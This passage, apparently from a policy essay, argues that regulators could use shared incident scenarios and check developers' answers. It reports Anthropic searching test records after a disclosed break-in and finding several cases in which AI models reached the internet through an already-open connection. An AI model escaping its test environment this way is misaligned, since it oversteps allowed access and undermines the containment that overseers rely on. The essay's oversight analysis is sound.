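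A scenario can also be useful when its assumed cause is wrong. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began to search its own test records for similar escapes. It found none, but the search was close enough to expose a different fault. By the next day, Anthropic had found three cases in which AI models had reached the internet through a connection that was already open.

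Anthropic did that search voluntarily. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the attacks, and Anthropic had not yet been able to reach the third. Google's incidents happened in May, Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July, and the public learned of the incidents in mid-September. A regulator with a common scenario could have asked every developer for an answer by the same date. The regulator would also have needed to check the answers, because Anthropic's first search missed a set of test records that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic found those records only while gathering material for METR's independent review. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.
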